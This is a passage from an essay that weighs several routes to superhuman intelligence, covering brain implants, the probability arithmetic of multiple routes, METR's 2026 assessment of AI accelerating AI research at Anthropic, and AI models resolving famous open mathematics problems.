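- The brain probably has other bottlenecks, so a faster connection might not make it think better.
- Each brain represents concepts in its own way, so one brain could not simply download from another.

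Implants have improved much since he wrote, but mostly by restoring lost abilities. Longterm Wiki's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* counts seven patients with implants from Elon Musk's company Neuralink as of 2025, who could move a cursor and play games. It says speech can be decoded from brain activity at about 50 to 62 words a minute. The upper figure matches a 2023 study by Francis Willett and colleagues, in which a program decoded sentences that a woman who could no longer speak clearly was trying to say. With a large vocabulary, the program got about one word in four wrong. By the same estimate for English, 62 words a minute is about 5 bits a second, well short of the 100 bits a second that Vinge wanted for stroke patients in 1993.

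Research outside the implant field has lent support to the third objection. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that human behaviour of every kind, from typing to playing video games, runs at about 10 bits a second, although the senses take in around a billion. If thought itself is that slow, most of a wider channel's capacity would go unused. Their figure measures only behaviour, though, and much of thinking may never show up in it.

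Bostrom's point about private codes still looks right, but it is a less decisive objection than it once seemed. Researchers have to train each decoder on one patient's own recordings, as he would have predicted, but a program can learn that patient's code well enough to produce sentences. So far, programs have done this mainly with signals for moving the mouth and tongue, and abstract ideas may be far harder to decode.

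### The argument from many routes

Vinge and Bostrom both treated the length of the list as evidence. Vinge called the broad range of projects one of the strongest arguments that the Singularity was likely. He counted hundreds of thousands of serious researchers on his four paths, many of whom did not know they were part of the enterprise. Bostrom wrote that the existence of many paths "should increase our confidence that we will eventually get there." The reasoning, in steps, is roughly:

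1. There are several different routes to superhuman intelligence.
2. Each has a fair chance of success.
3. If one fails, the others still have a fair chance.
4. So at least one is much more likely to succeed than any particular route is.

A commenter on *SRG 4* rejected the first three steps, writing that there aren't really many paths and that they are not independent. The commenter argued that organisations, implants and enhanced people all have limits, so only digital minds have a realistic chance of going far beyond anything that exists now.

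Suppose there are four routes to superhuman intelligence, each with a 20 per cent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 59 per cent. If either all succeed or all fail, that chance is only 20 per cent, the same as with a single route.

The truth is probably in between. Suppose every route needs some shared condition, such as several more decades of peace and well-funded science, and that this condition holds with probability *c*. If the routes are otherwise independent, and each still has a 20 per cent chance overall, the chance that at least one succeeds is

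*P* = *c* · (1 − (1 − 0.2/*c*)⁴)

| Chance that the shared condition holds | Chance that at least one route succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100% (fully independent routes) | 59% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 20% (routes stand or fall together) | 20% |

*P* can never exceed *c*, however many routes there are. Adding routes helps against obstacles that block one route, but not against those that block all of them.

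The number of routes also matters less once one route is far ahead. If AI has a 90 per cent chance of success and three other routes have 5 per cent each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 91.4 per cent, even if they are fully independent. The number of routes mattered more in 2014, when Bostrom wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that several paths should get there eventually but nobody knew which would be first.

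### What the routes share

Vinge noted in 1993 that AI, networks and interfaces all depend largely on better hardware, and Digital Gaia does too. A long halt in chip production would hold back all four, and a war or a collapse in research funding might as well. All four also depend on the assumption that intelligence far above the human level is possible and useful. This is more plausible now that AI exceeds people in some fields, but it is still an assumption for most kinds of work.

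Genetic enhancement is the most independent of the five routes. It faces different obstacles, such as growing human eggs in the laboratory and laws on embryos, and a strict international ban on advanced AI would not affect it. The same ban would badly damage the other routes, because their most ambitious versions now rely on AI to combine people's knowledge, decode brain signals or control devices. Because those four share this dependence, the list looks more like two routes than five.

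Success on one route could also speed up the others. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, described human brainpower as arguably the chief factor limiting how fast civilisation develops. Anything that relieved this shortage would help with every route. Cleverer people could build better AI, and better AI could design implants or find the genetic variants that affect intelligence. If most routes eventually lead to machine superintelligence, as Bostrom expected, they are partly successive stages of one process. That makes superintelligence more likely, but for a different reason than having several independent chances of reaching it.

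If AI becomes superhuman before today's selected embryos grow up, their extra IQ points will also come too late to affect whether superhuman intelligence arrives. Vinge considered a similar possibility in 2010. He had come to think that the best precedent was the Cambrian explosion, about half a billion years ago, when a great variety of complex animals appeared in a geologically short time. He asked whether every possible kind of mind would appear in the same way, or whether the "first-movers" would block the rest. He noted that people and their near-term enhancements are first movers of a sort, so they might at least influence the early stages.

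All this gives us less reason to treat the slower routes as backups, as people often do. It doesn't weaken the conclusion that at least one route will succeed, since one is enough.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress so far has been very uneven, and the clearest sign is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of this. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR studied the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding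 Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that help from AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Messier work may not have sped up as much as well-specified tasks, whose answers a program can grade. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, because the public models alone also fit a single jump in progress with an otherwise unchanged pace.

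In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what a doubling would imply. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. AI systems improve through more computing and through better methods. If only the methods speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Better methods require both researchers' work and computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the pace is proportional to √(work × computing). With the same computing, a pace two to three times as fast needs four to nine times as much work.
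3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the gain in researchers' work may now need to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which fits, but such reports may be unreliable. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The second step also assumes that researchers' work and computing count equally. If researchers' work counts for more, the gain can be smaller.

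Cotra compares the effect to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it with any amount of hiring. This matters for the network route because one person working ten times as fast avoids the coordination that a ten-person team needs. If her estimate is right, these researchers already get something close to Vinge's weak superhumanity from machines for part of their work.

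Cotra says that a naive extrapolation, in which each gain brings the next one sooner, leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The loop is still incomplete. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported in August 2026 that people still chose the research goals, validated the results and ran the computing.

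In principle, the AI route is easier to stop than a network with billions of users, because a few companies run it. But those companies also compete with each other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, while METR was finding that Anthropic had sped up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

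### The count of open problems

Progress in mathematics can be measured by the problems solved rather than by research speed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. AI systems solved some of the problems by themselves, and people with heavy AI help solved others. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

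These results are deeper than any that an online crowd has produced. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model, and counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing, which they say rules out the use of swarms like the 10,000-agent ones OpenAI had used before. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, so the model did not succeed mainly by finding exceptions.

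A count of this kind is only a loose guide to how hard a problem is, because papers often mention a problem when it is famous or useful to other work. The count also covers only one field, which suits AI unusually well because programs can check proofs. No comparable count exists for history, law or management.

### The human network behind the results

Evans and his co-authors, who expect the next leap to come from collectives of people and agents, could cite these results as support, because a model that has learned from centuries of mathematics is arguably a new way of combining what a human network knows. The mathematician Roman Sauer gives an example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). His favourite trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another borrowed from a different field. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert extended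 in a later paper. The trick and both papers appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer thought could not be further apart.

People also supply the problems. Tao (2026) warns that mathematicians' stock of good open questions is being mined like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent endless new questions, such as asking for some remote digit of pi, but answering most of them would teach nobody anything.

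People also do much of the work after an AI produces a result. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, a protest against an event at Caltech where participants would prompt AI models to attack research problems, complains that mathematicians have to verify, explain and sometimes discredit AI results without pay or credit. In August Alpöge had announced a result about the six-dimensional sphere in a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude. The Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid, quoted in Quanta Magazine, called the paper "so poorly written". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects the ideas in OpenAI's papers to be useful once the relevant mathematicians understand them, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI as well.

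This shows that AI mathematics depends on a human network, but so does human mathematics. Sauer also learned from other people's papers. Before the models arrived, mathematicians already had the trick, the papers, the problems and the Internet, but they resolved at most four of the top 100 in any earlier year. The models therefore account for most of the recent jump, although they started from knowledge that the network supplied.

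The network's remaining share of the work may also shrink. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of OpenAI's 372 results came with a complete proof in Lean, though someone still had to confirm that the formal statements matched the original problems. Choosing which questions to ask looks harder to hand over, partly because it depends on what people want to understand.
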